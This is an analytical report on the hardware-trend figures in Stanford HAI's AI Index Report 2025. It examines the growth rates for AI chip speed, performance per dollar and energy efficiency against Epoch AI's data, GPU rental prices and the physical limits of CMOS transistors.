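# AI hardware cost and energy efficiency trends in the AI Index Report 2025

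## What the report says and where its figures come from

The AI Index is a yearly statistical survey of artificial intelligence that covers research, business, policy, education and public opinion. A committee of experts from universities and industry leads it at Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). The eighth edition came out on April 7, 2025. Its short Section 1.4 covers AI chips, the processors on which developers train and run AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first made for video games but also suit neural networks. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best-known chips built for AI from the start. The rate at which AI chips improve matters for forecasting AI because it determines how much computation developers will get per dollar and per watt in a few years.

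Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gives three yearly rates of improvement in AI hardware. Peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic grew about 43% a year from 2008 to 2024, doubling every 1.9 years. Hardware with a fixed level of performance became 30% cheaper each year. Energy efficiency, the computation a chip performs per unit of energy, improved by about 40% a year. The takeaways on the web page for the whole report, Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025), include the 30% and 40% figures but omit the 43% figure and don't specify which chips or years the figures cover.

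HAI took all of these rates from Epoch AI, which it credits. Epoch AI is a research group that collects data on AI models and the hardware behind them, and Robi Rahman had published the rates there in short notes a few months earlier. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024), published on October 23, gives the cost estimate as a rise in performance per dollar, which is not the same as a 30% fall in cost. The energy figure comes from *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024).

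### Peak speed and number formats

Engineers measure a chip's speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers stored in the computer's version of scientific notation. Nvidia's H100, a data center GPU from 2022, performs 989 trillion of them per second in 16-bit arithmetic.

That speed is the chip's peak performance, the highest rate its manufacturer says it can reach. Real workloads run slower because the chip spends part of its time waiting for data. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), AI training reaches between 20% and 70% of peak, depending on the size of the model and how the developer divides the work among chips. Peak speed and useful speed therefore grow at the same rate only if that share holds steady. It may not, because Epoch found in the same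 study that the rate at which chips move data in and out of memory doubled only about every four years, much more slowly than their arithmetic speed.

A chip also has several peak speeds, one for each number format it supports. The format determines how many bits the chip uses to store a number. FP32 uses 32 bits, Nvidia's TF32 uses 19, and FP16 and Google's variant, BF16, use 16. Numbers with fewer bits are less precise, but they take up less memory and need smaller circuits, so more circuits fit on the chip. Neural networks tolerate the loss of precision fairly well. In 2017, chip makers also began adding tensor cores, circuits that do only matrix arithmetic, which makes up most of a neural network's computation.

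A chip's speed depends heavily on the number format it uses. Epoch AI lists Nvidia's A100, from 2020, at 19 trillion FLOP/s in FP32, 78 trillion in ordinary FP16 and 310 trillion in FP16 on the tensor cores, a sixteenfold range. Across the chips in the 2023 study, switching from FP32 to FP16 on tensor cores made them about eight times faster on average. At the pace Epoch measured for FP32, an eightfold improvement takes about seven years.

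A growth rate for AI hardware means little without knowing the number format and whether it changed between the first chip and the last. HAI's own chart of Nvidia's data center GPUs has this problem. Peak 16-bit speed rises 53-fold from the P100 of 2016 to the H100, in about six and a half years. That is 85% a year, twice the headline rate, but it includes a one-time gain from adding tensor cores, which the P100 lacks and its successor, the V100, has. Measured from the V100, growth is 48% a year.

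A faster number format brings no benefit until developers adopt it, which has taken years in the past. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* reports that FP16 and BF16 each reached half of training runs by around the third year and became the default within five. If the 8-bit format FP8 followed the same pattern, it would become standard around 2028, well after the first data sheets to advertise it.

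### Epoch's hardware database

The data behind all three rates come from Epoch AI's *Data on Machine Learning Hardware* (2024), a public database that opened with just over 100 chips and now has more than 180. Epoch AI explains that it starts with its list of notable AI models (those that advanced the state of the art, drew many citations or had historical importance) and records every chip used to train them. It then adds chips with no such training run on record if the maker clearly meant them for machine learning, judging by the description, supported number formats or chip family. The database also includes GPUs and TPUs that large cloud companies rent out for AI work, but excludes ordinary CPUs.

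The sample consists of chips that AI developers chose or might plausibly have chosen, and it leans toward good ones. Epoch noticed in 2023 that the AI chips in its data were consistently among the fastest on the market at release. This bias raises the level of the trend but doesn't necessarily change its slope. When Epoch compared the AI chips with a much larger set of general GPUs, the slopes were nearly the same.

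Epoch takes chip speeds from manufacturers' data sheets. Prices are harder to find, and Epoch compiles them from news coverage, hardware catalogs and price archives. The price field gives a chip's price at release in that year's dollars, not adjusted for bulk discounts; for the A100 it is $15,000. Buyers of whole clusters usually negotiate in private, so they may have paid quite different prices. The release date is the first day a customer could rent, buy or use the chip, not counting pre-orders.

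When a data sheet lacks a number or the number would make no sense for that chip, Epoch AI leaves the field blank, so some trends are based on fewer chips than others. Of the 47 AI chips in the 2023 study, 45 had a usable FP32 speed and 43 had an energy figure, but only 33 had a price of any kind. Google's TPUs, for example, had no release price because Google did not sell them when Epoch compiled the list.

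### From a list of chips to a yearly rate

If a quantity grows by the same percentage every year, its logarithm grows by the same amount every year, so a plot of the logarithm against time is a straight line. This is why analysts fit trends like these on a logarithmic scale. The slope of the line gives the yearly rate.

Two chips are enough to illustrate the calculation. Nvidia's GeForce GTX 280, a gaming card from June 2008, has a peak FP32 speed of 0.62 trillion FLOP/s. Nvidia's B200, released 15.75 years later in March 2024, reaches 62 trillion, a hundred times as much. The base-10 logarithm of 100 is 2, so on a logarithmic scale the line between the two chips rises by 2 / 15.75 = 0.127 a year. Raising 10 to the power of 0.127 gives 1.34, or growth of 34% a year. The doubling time for a yearly growth rate r is ln 2 / ln(1 + r), which here is 0.693 / 0.293, or about 2.4 years. With HAI's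 43%, the same formula gives 1.9 years.

No line passes through the points for all hundred chips, so the analyst chooses the one with the smallest overall error. Rahman's notes list the resulting rates but do not describe the regression. Epoch AI did describe its method for a later analysis of chip sales. It fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the data, converted the slope to a yearly rate and a doubling time, and calculated an uncertainty interval by repeatedly resampling the data.

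A plain fit of this kind counts each chip once, however many were sold, so weak entries affect the line as much as strong ones. Epoch AI's table lists Intel's Gaudi 3, from September 2024, at 29 trillion FLOP/s for ordinary FP16 calculations, slightly below Nvidia's V100 from 2017. Its tensor speed is 1,700 trillion FLOP/s. Gaudi 3 therefore shows no progress over the V100 in a fit to the ordinary speeds, but a fit to the tensor speeds would give a very different result.

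### The 2023 study

Epoch had estimated all three trends once before, in a November 2023 study of 47 AI chips from 2010 to 2023. For comparison, the study also covered 1,948 general GPUs from 2006 to 2021. It used FP32 throughout because only seven or eight of the AI chips had recorded tensor speeds, which Epoch thought were too few to estimate a trend.

To calculate performance per dollar, Epoch adjusted each chip's release price for inflation and spread it over two years of use. If a chip had no release price, Epoch used Google Cloud's rental price on July 3, 2023 and assumed that 40% of it was profit. To calculate energy efficiency, Epoch divided the chip's peak speed by its thermal design power, the heat in watts that the cooling system must be able to remove.

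Epoch used bootstrapping to estimate the uncertainty. It drew a random sample from the chips, allowing the same chip to appear more than once, fitted the line again, and repeated this 1,000 times. The middle 90% of the estimates form the interval, which measures how much the result depends on which chips happened to be in the data. It does not measure whether the prices were wrong or whether FP32 was the right format to look at.

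| | Doubling time in the 2023 study (90% interval) | The same as a yearly rate | Rate in Rahman's 2024 notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak performance | 2.3 years (2.1 to 2.6) | 35% | 43%, later 36% |
| Performance per dollar | 2.1 years (1.6 to 2.9) | 39% | 30% |
| Energy efficiency | 3.0 years (2.7 to 3.3) | 26% | 40% |

The general GPUs gave similar results, with doubling times of 2.3 years for speed, 2.5 for performance per dollar and 2.7 for energy efficiency. This is some evidence that the results for the 47 chips were not due to chance.

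The 2023 and 2024 estimates do not measure quite the same things. Rahman looked only at leading chips, using 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores, while the 2023 study looked at the whole set of chips in FP32. The 2023 interval for growth in performance per dollar, equivalent to 27% to 54% a year, includes the 2024 estimate of 30%. The 2023 interval for energy efficiency is 23% to 29% a year, well below the 2024 estimate of 40%, but a faster rate is expected given how much tensor cores improved performance.

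### The revision of the 43% figure

Epoch has since lowered the speed growth figure that HAI quoted, from 43% a year to 36%. The new figure appears in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024), a note that had this title by April 2026 but still carries its original date of 2024. Over eight years, speed increases 17-fold at 43% a year and 12-fold at 36%.

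Rahman gives no reason for the change. The most likely reason is that the database grew. It has added dozens of chips since 2024, many from smaller makers whose products trail Nvidia's, and each addition can change the estimated trend. The new rate is also almost identical to the 35% in the 2023 study, and Rahman adds that speeds in 32-bit arithmetic have followed a similar trend. This makes 36% easier to believe than 43%. Another Epoch AI estimate fits less well. When it announced the database, Epoch AI put growth in raw operations per second at around 20% a year, with further gains from tensor cores and shorter number formats, but it did not specify the period or chips covered.

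Even the revised rate may be only approximate, because the 16-bit trend seems to cover about half as many years as HAI's wording implies. HAI dated the trend to 2008–2024, but the earliest 16-bit speeds in the table that Epoch now publishes are for the P100 of April 2016. The longer period fits the FP32 chips in the same chart.

Some figures for the newest chips may also be wrong. Rahman mentions tensor cores as a source of *additional* gains, so the 16-bit rate presumably comes from the column for ordinary FP16. For the H100, that column lists 130 trillion FLOP/s, while the tensor column lists 990 trillion. For the B200, both columns list 2,200 trillion. If these entries were correct, ordinary 16-bit speed would have risen seventeenfold in eighteen months while FP32 speed fell slightly, which seems implausible. It seems more likely that the B200's tensor speed was entered in both columns.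 The same may be true of AMD's MI300X, whose two entries also match. Errors like these among the most recent chips would make the trend line too steep.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) no longer gives a growth rate for peak performance. Section 1.2 extends the chart of peak performance to 2025 but describes the growth only as exponential. Neither that section nor the chapter's ten highlights includes a yearly figure for the cost of hardware, though the chapter still compares the energy efficiency of today's leading chips with that of chips from a decade ago.

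## Computing performance per dollar

Rahman's 30% is a yearly rise in performance per dollar, while Stanford HAI's 30% is a yearly fall in the cost of a fixed level of performance. If performance per dollar rises by 30%, the same performance costs 1 / 1.3 = 0.77 times as much as it did a year earlier, a fall of 23%. For the cost to fall by 30%, performance per dollar has to rise by 43% (1 / 0.7 = 1.43), and the difference between the two rates compounds each year.

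| | If performance per dollar rises 30% a year | If cost falls 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar, yearly change | +30% | +43% |
| Cost per unit of performance, yearly change | −23% | −30% |
| Doubling time of performance per dollar | 2.6 years | 1.9 years |
| Gain over five years | 3.7-fold | 5.9-fold |
| Gain over ten years | 14-fold | 35-fold |

HAI's wording therefore implies that speed per dollar grew 43% a year, the same rate it gives for peak speed. The match is a coincidence, because if both had grown at the same rate, the price of a leading chip would have stayed flat, but it has risen a lot.

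Rahman's version is better supported. Epoch AI explains in its method notes that it used chip prices "to calculate the rate of improvement in performance per dollar", so the 30% is a rise in the performance a dollar buys. HAI gives no calculation of its own to support a 30% fall in cost.

### How Epoch priced the chips

A data center GPU needs a server to run, and the server adds substantially to the cost. Epoch AI therefore based its prices on Nvidia's DGX, a ready-made server with eight GPUs. It divided the server's full price at each GPU's release by eight, so that each GPU's price includes an eighth of the cost of the other components and the hardware that links the GPUs. It then converted all prices to the price level of October 2022, when the H100 came out, using a producer price index for the data industry rather than consumer prices.

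This makes different generations comparable, but the estimate then depends on the price of one company's product line. Companies that build their own servers pay different prices. The trend could also shift if the rest of the server became more or less expensive relative to the GPUs.

### From the P100 to the H100

HAI illustrates the trend with four Nvidia data center GPUs. It lists each GPU's speed and speed per dollar, and dividing the first by the second gives the price HAI used.

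| GPU | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Billion FLOP/s per dollar | Implied price |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | 18.7 | 1.3 | $14,000 |
| V100 (2017) | 125 | 6.7 | $19,000 |
| A100 (2020) | 312 | 13 | $24,000 |
| H100 (2022) | 989 | 22 | $45,000 |

These prices include a share of the server, so they are well above what buyers paid for the chips alone. Epoch AI estimates that buyers paid about $30,000 for an H100 chip in 2023. From the P100 to the H100, speed rose 53-fold and the implied price about threefold, so performance per dollar rose 16.9-fold.

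That is much faster than 30% a year. The rate is about 55% a year if the period ends with the H100's release in October 2022, and 61% if it ends with the chip's announcement that March. But if the comparison starts one generation later, with the V100, performance per dollar rises only 3.3-fold, or 25% a year to the release and 28% to the announcement.

Most of the difference comes from the V100's tensor cores, which raise its 16-bit performance from about 30 trillion FLOP/s to 125 trillion. Without them, at its implied price of $19,000, the V100 would deliver 1.6 billion FLOP/s per dollar, only about a quarter more than the P100. The tensor cores therefore multiplied performance per dollar by about four. Dividing the 16.9-fold gain by this factor leaves roughly a fourfold gain over six and a half years, or about 24% a year, nearly the same as the rate from the V100 onward.

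HAI's example is therefore a poor illustration of its headline figure. Extrapolating the 16.9-fold gain assumes that Nvidia will find something as good as tensor cores about every six years. It might, but data from four chips is no evidence that it will.

### The 2022 study of GPU prices

An earlier Epoch AI study, from 2022, had a much larger sample of prices, though most of the chips were not bought for AI. Epoch merged two existing lists of GPUs and removed duplicates, leaving 470 models from AMD, Intel and Nvidia released from 2006 to 2021. It measured speed in 32-bit arithmetic and fitted a line to the whole set and to several subsets. Its doubling times, converted here to yearly rates, were as follows:

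| Group of GPUs | Number | Doubling time of performance per dollar (95% interval) | The same as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 470 | 2.46 years (2.24 to 2.72) | 33% (29% to 36%) |
| Used in machine learning research | 26 | 2.07 years (1.54 to 3.13) | 40% (25% to 57%) |
| Best value in each month | 57 | 2.95 years (2.54 to 3.52) | 26% (22% to 31%) |
| All with a 16-bit speed on record | 91 | 2.30 years (1.69 to 3.62) | 35% (21% to 51%) |

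Epoch trusted the 40% figure for machine learning GPUs less than the 33% figure for the whole set, although the 40% seems the most relevant here. The early machine learning GPUs in the data offered middling value for money, while the later ones were among the best on the market. Part of the rise may therefore come from AI researchers choosing better chips, or spending more to get them, rather than from chips improving faster, and that kind of gain ends once everyone is buying the best chips. The sample was also small enough that the difference from other GPUs could be due to chance.

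Epoch estimated a doubling time of about 2.5 years and considered anything below two years or above three implausible, which gives a plausible range of 26% to 41% growth a year. Rahman's reading, a 30% rise in performance per dollar, is within that range, while HAI's 43% is just above it. This favors Rahman's reading, though not decisively, because the study covers an earlier period and mostly 32-bit arithmetic. The 39% that Epoch found for AI chips in its 2023 study is also within the range.

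In Epoch's survey of estimates published before 2022, the time for performance per dollar to rise tenfold ranged from about 5 to 15 years. Much of this variation came from the choice of chips and number formats. A 2019 analysis by Bergal, for instance, found that GPU performance per dollar doubled every 4.4 years in 32-bit arithmetic but every 1.8 years for a faster 16-bit operation that combines a multiplication and an addition. Epoch put little weight on the 1.8-year figure because that analysis tracked only the record holders, which left nine data points.

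### What the average dollar bought from 2023 to 2025

All of these estimates count each model of chip once, so they describe what was on sale and not what people bought. In 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate that weights chips by sales. For each quarter, it divided the combined speed of all the AI chips sold by the money spent on them:

performance per dollar = Σ (speed of chip *i* × units sold) / Σ (price of chip *i* × units sold)

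The sums cover 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. The result is their average performance per dollar, weighted by each chip's share of that quarter's spending.

In the last quarter of 2025, buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips, 79% of it on two models from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the GB200 and the GB300. The GB200 delivered 1.8 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price, and the GB300 delivered 2.3 times as much. Google's TPU v6e delivered 5.9 times as much but accounted for under 3% of spending, so it had little effect on the spending-weighted average. That average was about 2.3 times the H100's figure, up from about 0.9 times in the first quarter of 2023.

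Epoch fitted a line to the logarithms of the twelve quarterly averages and found growth of 49% a year after adjusting for inflation, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Growth of 49% a year is equivalent to doubling every 1.7 years. Without the inflation adjustment, growth was 45% a year.

Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, when most spending went to the H100 and the similar H200. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. By the end of 2025 the switch was largely over, and the average rose only 2% or 3% in the final quarter. The fitted rate of 49% a year is sensitive to this timing. Comparing just the first and last quarters gives a 2.5-fold gain in two and three-quarter years, or 40% a year.

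The new estimate's interval of 36% to 66% excludes Rahman's 30%. Because the new estimate measures something different in several ways, this gap does not establish that progress has sped up or that HAI's implied 43% was right.

- It multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one, so a chip gets no credit just for handling shorter numbers. The 2024 estimate compared chips in 16-bit arithmetic instead.
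- It uses the price of the chip or module without the rest of the server.
- For Google's and Amazon's chips it uses what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, because neither sold its chips to outside customers during the period. These costs leave out the kind of profit margin that Nvidia charges, so the chips look cheaper than they would to an outside buyer.
- It adjusts for inflation with consumer prices.

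The short period probably matters more than any of these. Three years is only long enough for one change of hardware generation, so the 49% depends on how big that improvement was. Resampling the twelve quarters can't show how big the next improvement will be.

In the same analysis, Epoch calculates that the GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at launch but is about 200 times as fast, which makes it 37 times as cost-effective. Over the nine years between them, that is also a gain of 49% a year. But the P100 has no tensor cores, and removing the same factor of four as before leaves about 27% a year, which is closer to the older estimates.

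### The price of an H100

The price of an H100 has fallen much more slowly than the reported 30% a year for hardware of a given performance. Epoch AI estimates that buyers paid about $30,000 for one in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025, a fall of 7% a year. At 30% a year, the price would have dropped to under $15,000 by 2025, and even at 23%, to under $18,000. Epoch rounds these prices and assumes a gradual decline, but only an enormous error could hide a fall of that size.

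Rents are a second test, and perhaps a better one, because many AI developers rent chips by the hour from cloud companies. For a while, the rent of an H100 followed the trend. The research firm SemiAnalysis surveys buyers and sellers every month and publishes the price range of the middle half of contracts. In the price history accompanying its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the range for one-year contracts fell from $2.70 to $3.40 per hour in the first half of 2023 to $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025. The midpoint fell 21% a year, close to the 23% that Rahman's figure implies.

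One-year rents then rose almost 40%, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). SemiAnalysis has a financial interest in the market, since it sells rental data and arranges some rentals itself. TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* (2026) cites industry sources in China who put the increase since October lower, at 20% to 30%. The midpoint of SemiAnalysis's range was $2.40 in April 2026, compared with about $1.40 if rents had fallen steadily by 23% a year from early 2023.

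Most people in the industry had expected the H100 to get cheaper, because Blackwell chips do the same work at a much lower cost. SemiAnalysis attributes the price increase mainly to demand, which grew faster than companies could install new chips as AI agents that work through long tasks, image and video generators, and freely downloadable models all needed computing power at once. Memory prices also soared, and server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had gone up, which led some cloud companies to delay or abandon new data centers. With nothing else available, customers renewed their H100 contracts, some at the rate they had signed two or three years earlier.

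### Rents in late 2026

Reports from the autumn of 2026 seem to contradict each other, partly because they cover different chips and contracts. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reported that the H100 rented for $3.28 an hour on the trading platform Ornn on September 7, up 22% in a month. By mid-October, an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74, while the median rate advertised by cloud companies, which customers don't necessarily pay, was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

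At the end of November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described an oversupply that had built up within weeks. The Chinese newswire Cailian Press (财联社) summarized the numbers on December 1 in *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026). Rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had dropped 30% to 40% in a few weeks. On Ornn, the hourly rent of a B200 without a long contract had fallen 8.8% between November 8 and 24. SpaceX had cut its rate for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, although Elon Musk said prices for the large clusters used to train big models were still rising.

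Rents for Blackwell chips were falling by the end of November, at least outside the largest clusters. These figures do not cover the H100, whose rent was still 4.6% higher in mid-October than a month earlier. 财联社 attributes the decline to a new US export control order that left extra chips on the American market, higher borrowing costs, and data centers that companies could not finish on time, all of which have little to do with chip design.

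A defender of the 30% trend can reply that none of this contradicts it, because the trend compares new chips with earlier new chips at their launch prices and doesn't cover what a three-year-old chip sells or rents for. At the end of 2024, a buyer could get nearly twice as much performance per dollar from a GB200 as from an H100 in the same quarter, regardless of the H100's earlier price. In that sense, the cost of a fixed amount of performance did fall for buyers who could get the new chip.

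This reply works for purchase prices but less well for developers who rent, because the owner of a scarce chip can keep most of the improvement as profit. 정 gives a September rent of $6.75 an hour for a B200, about 2.1 times the rent of an H100, and the B200 is about 2.2 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic. Renters of the B200, which was announced two years after the H100, therefore got only about 8% more peak speed per dollar. This comparison leaves out other advantages of the B200, such as more memory and faster arithmetic with shorter numbers, and the November falls in rent will have made it better value. Still, for much of 2026 the trend in purchase prices was a poor guide to what renters paid.

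Purchase prices may not keep improving steadily either. *Blackwell & Vera Rubin GPU Price Increase 2027* (Narahari, 2026), written for the computing marketplace Akash, describes an August 2026 Bloomberg report that Nvidia had told large customers to expect memory costs to raise prices by more than 15% on servers shipping in early 2027. The increases apply to servers with Blackwell chips or their successor, Rubin. A 15% price increase on an otherwise unchanged server reduces performance per dollar by 13%, which cancels about half of a year's progress at Rahman's rate.

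## Computing performance per watt

The second of Stanford HAI's two rates describes energy efficiency, which is a chip's peak speed divided by its power, in FLOP/s per watt. A watt is one joule per second, so the same number gives the operations per joule of energy. HAI writes "FLOP per watt" in the text of its 2025 report, which leaves out the time, but the axis of its chart has the correct unit and the slip does not affect the numbers.

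If energy efficiency grows 40% a year, it doubles about every two years, and the energy per operation falls by 29% a year (1 / 1.4 = 0.71). HAI confused the corresponding two rates for cost, but not for energy efficiency.

Rahman calculated the 40% figure from leading chips' peak 16-bit tensor speed and rated power, so it describes their theoretical maximum efficiency. For the H100, 989 trillion FLOP/s divided by 700 watts gives 1.4 trillion FLOP/s per watt. In October 2024, Rahman listed one chip above it, Meta's in-house MTIA, at up to 2.1 trillion. Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, an overview page with entries up to September 2026, still gives roughly 40% a year.

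HAI's growth rates for speed and efficiency are hard to reconcile. Speed equals efficiency times power, so if speed grew 43% a year and efficiency 40%, the power of a typical chip rose only 2% a year. With Epoch's revised 36% for speed, it would have fallen. But HAI's figures imply about 250 watts for the P100, and the H100 needs almost three times that. The two rates probably cover different chips and circuits, since the speed trend seems to use ordinary 16-bit arithmetic and the efficiency trend uses tensor cores. Dividing one rate by the other therefore doesn't show how much power future chips will need.

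### From the P100 to the B100

HAI illustrates the trend with two Nvidia chips. The P100 (April 2016) delivers 74 billion FLOP/s per watt, and the B100 (March 2024) delivers 2.5 trillion, 33.8 times as much. This is an average increase of 56% a year over 7.9 years. An increase of 40% a year would have produced only a 14-fold gain.

Efficiency can easily grow faster between two chips than along the fitted line if the first chip lies below the line and the last lies above it. A P100 one-third below the line and a B100 50% above it would be enough to explain the difference here. The P100 probably is below the line because it has no tensor cores, although HAI describes the chart as showing tensor arithmetic. A chip's rated power is the same whichever circuits it uses, so tensor cores raised efficiency as much as they raised speed, by a factor of about four. Without that factor, the efficiency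 gain from the P100 to the B100 is 8.4-fold, or 31% a year.

*Energy Efficiency of Servers* (Coroamă, Dumbravă and colleagues, 2025) gives an independent estimate between 40% and 56%: performance per watt in 16-bit arithmetic grew 49% a year over roughly a decade. The estimate uses the speed and rated power of about 40 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Google, collected for an energy program under the International Energy Agency. The sample isn't limited to leading chips, and release date accounts for only about two thirds of the variation in efficiency. The sample also starts before tensor cores arrived, which the paper calls a pivotal moment, so the 49% probably includes the same one-time gain as HAI's example. It is therefore weak evidence that Epoch's 40% is too low.

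Stanford HAI's next report implies slower improvement. In 2026, HAI wrote that leading chips deliver "about 10 times more computation per watt" than those of a decade ago. That is a gain of 26% a year, while 40% a year would give a 29-fold gain over the decade. HAI doesn't explain the change, and its chart, which still starts with the P100, doesn't support the new number. Ten times the P100's efficiency is 0.74 trillion FLOP/s per watt, about half of what the H100 reached in 2022. HAI may have meant "about 10 times" as a loose order of magnitude. Because HAI doesn't specify which two chips or which number format it compared, the new figure is not a reason to revise the 40%.

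### From the chip to the data center

AI chips need servers, networking and cooling, all of which use power. According to Stanford HAI, the chips accounted for 11.8 of the 29.6 gigawatts of AI data center capacity at the end of 2025, or 40%. HAI's source estimated the total by multiplying the chips' rated power by about 2.5. At that ratio, an H100's 1.4 trillion FLOP/s per watt becomes about 0.56 trillion per watt of data center capacity. Including the additional power lowers measured efficiency but changes its growth rate only if the chips' share of the power changes.

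In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) estimated the growth rate for whole systems. They searched company announcements, supercomputer rankings and Epoch's list of AI models, and found 501 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025. They included systems with at least 1% of the performance of the leading one at the time. By their estimate, the dataset covers 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and about half of the systems used for the 25 largest known training runs. They calculated the trends using only the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they opened.

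Among these leaders, peak 16-bit speed per watt of data center power grew 1.34-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 1.43. Epoch's estimate of 40% a year falls within that interval, so the two growth rates may not really differ. If they do, one plausible reason is the starting date, since the V100 already dominated AI supercomputers by 2019 and the jump to tensor cores mostly came before the study period. Without that jump, growth in HAI's example is similar, at 31% a year.

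Pilz and colleagues attribute nearly all of the improvement to better chips. Cooling and power conversion contributed less than 5% a year because they had little waste left to remove. This waste is usually measured by power usage effectiveness, the power a data center draws divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment, which was already close to the ideal of 1. The split between chips and other sources is partly an assumption, though. The researchers took the trend in power usage effectiveness from industry-wide data and, where owners had not reported a system's power, assumed that chips use a fixed share of the equipment's power. This method can't detect savings in networking or processors that happened independently of the AI chips.

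Efficiency grew much more slowly between the fastest system of January 2019 and that of March 2025. The first, Summit, had 27,648 V100s and needed 13 megawatts. The second, Colossus, had 200,000 H100s and H200s and needed an estimated 300 megawatts. Colossus has about 58 times the peak speed for 23 times the power, a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency, or 16% a year. This doesn't refute the 34% figure, because Summit opened before 2019 and is not in the fitted sample. It does show that comparing two selected systems can understate a trend as much as HAI's comparison of two selected chips overstates it.

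### Peak and measured efficiency

All of these figures divide the highest possible speed by the highest expected power. A working chip usually reaches neither:

measured efficiency = peak efficiency × (share of peak speed reached / share of rated power drawn)

An H100 that trains a model at 40% of its peak speed while drawing 80% of its rated power would deliver 0.7 trillion operations per joule, half the figure on its data sheet. As with speed, the trend in rated efficiency applies to real workloads only if the ratio of actual to rated efficiency stays constant.

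MLPerf Power is an industry benchmark that measures the electricity machines use while running standard AI tasks. In *MLPerf Power*, Tschand, Rajan and colleagues (2024) analyzed 1,841 results from 60 systems, ranging from tiny sensors to data center machines. They warn against using rated power instead of measuring, because it often far exceeds the power a machine draws. They also measure the whole system's power, because processors and network links are busy at different times from the AI chips.

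Their results show that hardware is only one source of efficiency. When companies submitted the same hardware to two successive versions of the benchmark, efficiency improved in 89% of cases, and by more than half in 18%. The main change was in the software. On two language models new to the benchmark, GPT-J and Llama 2, efficiency rose more than a hundredfold in about a year, far more than any new chip could deliver. Gains that large come from tuning software for a new task and soon run out. Efficiency on older tasks, such as image classification with ResNet, improved little in recent versions of the benchmark.

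Hardware gains can also be larger than the peak figures suggest. Tschand and colleagues ran the language model BERT with the same software on successive versions of a chip. Speed rose 1.72-fold while power fell to 38% of its original level, about a fourfold gain in efficiency. The benchmark's organizers had not verified this result, and it covers a single chip family.

Only 12 of the 1,841 results concern training, too few to test Epoch's trend there. In these results, when companies fine-tuned Llama 2 on more chips, training finished sooner but used more energy in total, because the chips spent more time exchanging data and the network also needed power. No chip's data sheet includes this extra energy. A developer who uses more chips to save time may therefore lose some of the efficiency gained from better chips.

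### How long efficiency can keep rising

Growth of 40% a year can't continue forever with today's transistors, because every operation has to switch some of them and charge the wires between them. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how little energy this could take. CMOS is the transistor technology in practically all current processors. Their model adds the two costs:

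energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

The first term is the energy for switching transistors and the second is the energy for charging wires. The formula omits leakage, the current that seeps through idle transistors, because a calculation showed it would probably be negligible. Each quantity is given as a range for the best chip engineers could ever build.

| Quantity | Range | Basis for the two ends |
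|---|---|---|
| Q, energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | Earlier estimates for reliable switching |
| N, switches per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 | A bare multiplier with a tenth of its transistors active; ten times the circuitry, all active |
| C, wire capacitance | 0.2 to 2 picofarads per centimeter | A tenfold improvement; today's value |
| L, average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nanometers | The smallest plausible transistors; an industry roadmap for 2037 |
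| V, voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | The lowest that seems practical; the same roadmap |

Switching and wiring each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation at the middle of these ranges on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues repeatedly drew random values from the ranges and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule for 4-bit arithmetic. If the energy for a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, which puts the 16-bit limit at 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, 207 times the H100's efficiency.

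The time left is ln(207) / ln(1 + r), where r is the yearly growth rate. At 40% a year, growth would end about 16 years after the H100's 2022 launch, around 2038. The estimated factor of 207 is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction. Because growth is exponential, an error of that size moves the date by only about five years.

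| Yearly growth | Years from 2022 if the limit is five times lower | Central estimate | Years if it is five times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (Rahman) | 11 | 16 | 21 |
| 34% (Pilz and colleagues) | 13 | 18 | 24 |
| 26% (Stanford HAI, 2026) | 16 | 23 | 30 |

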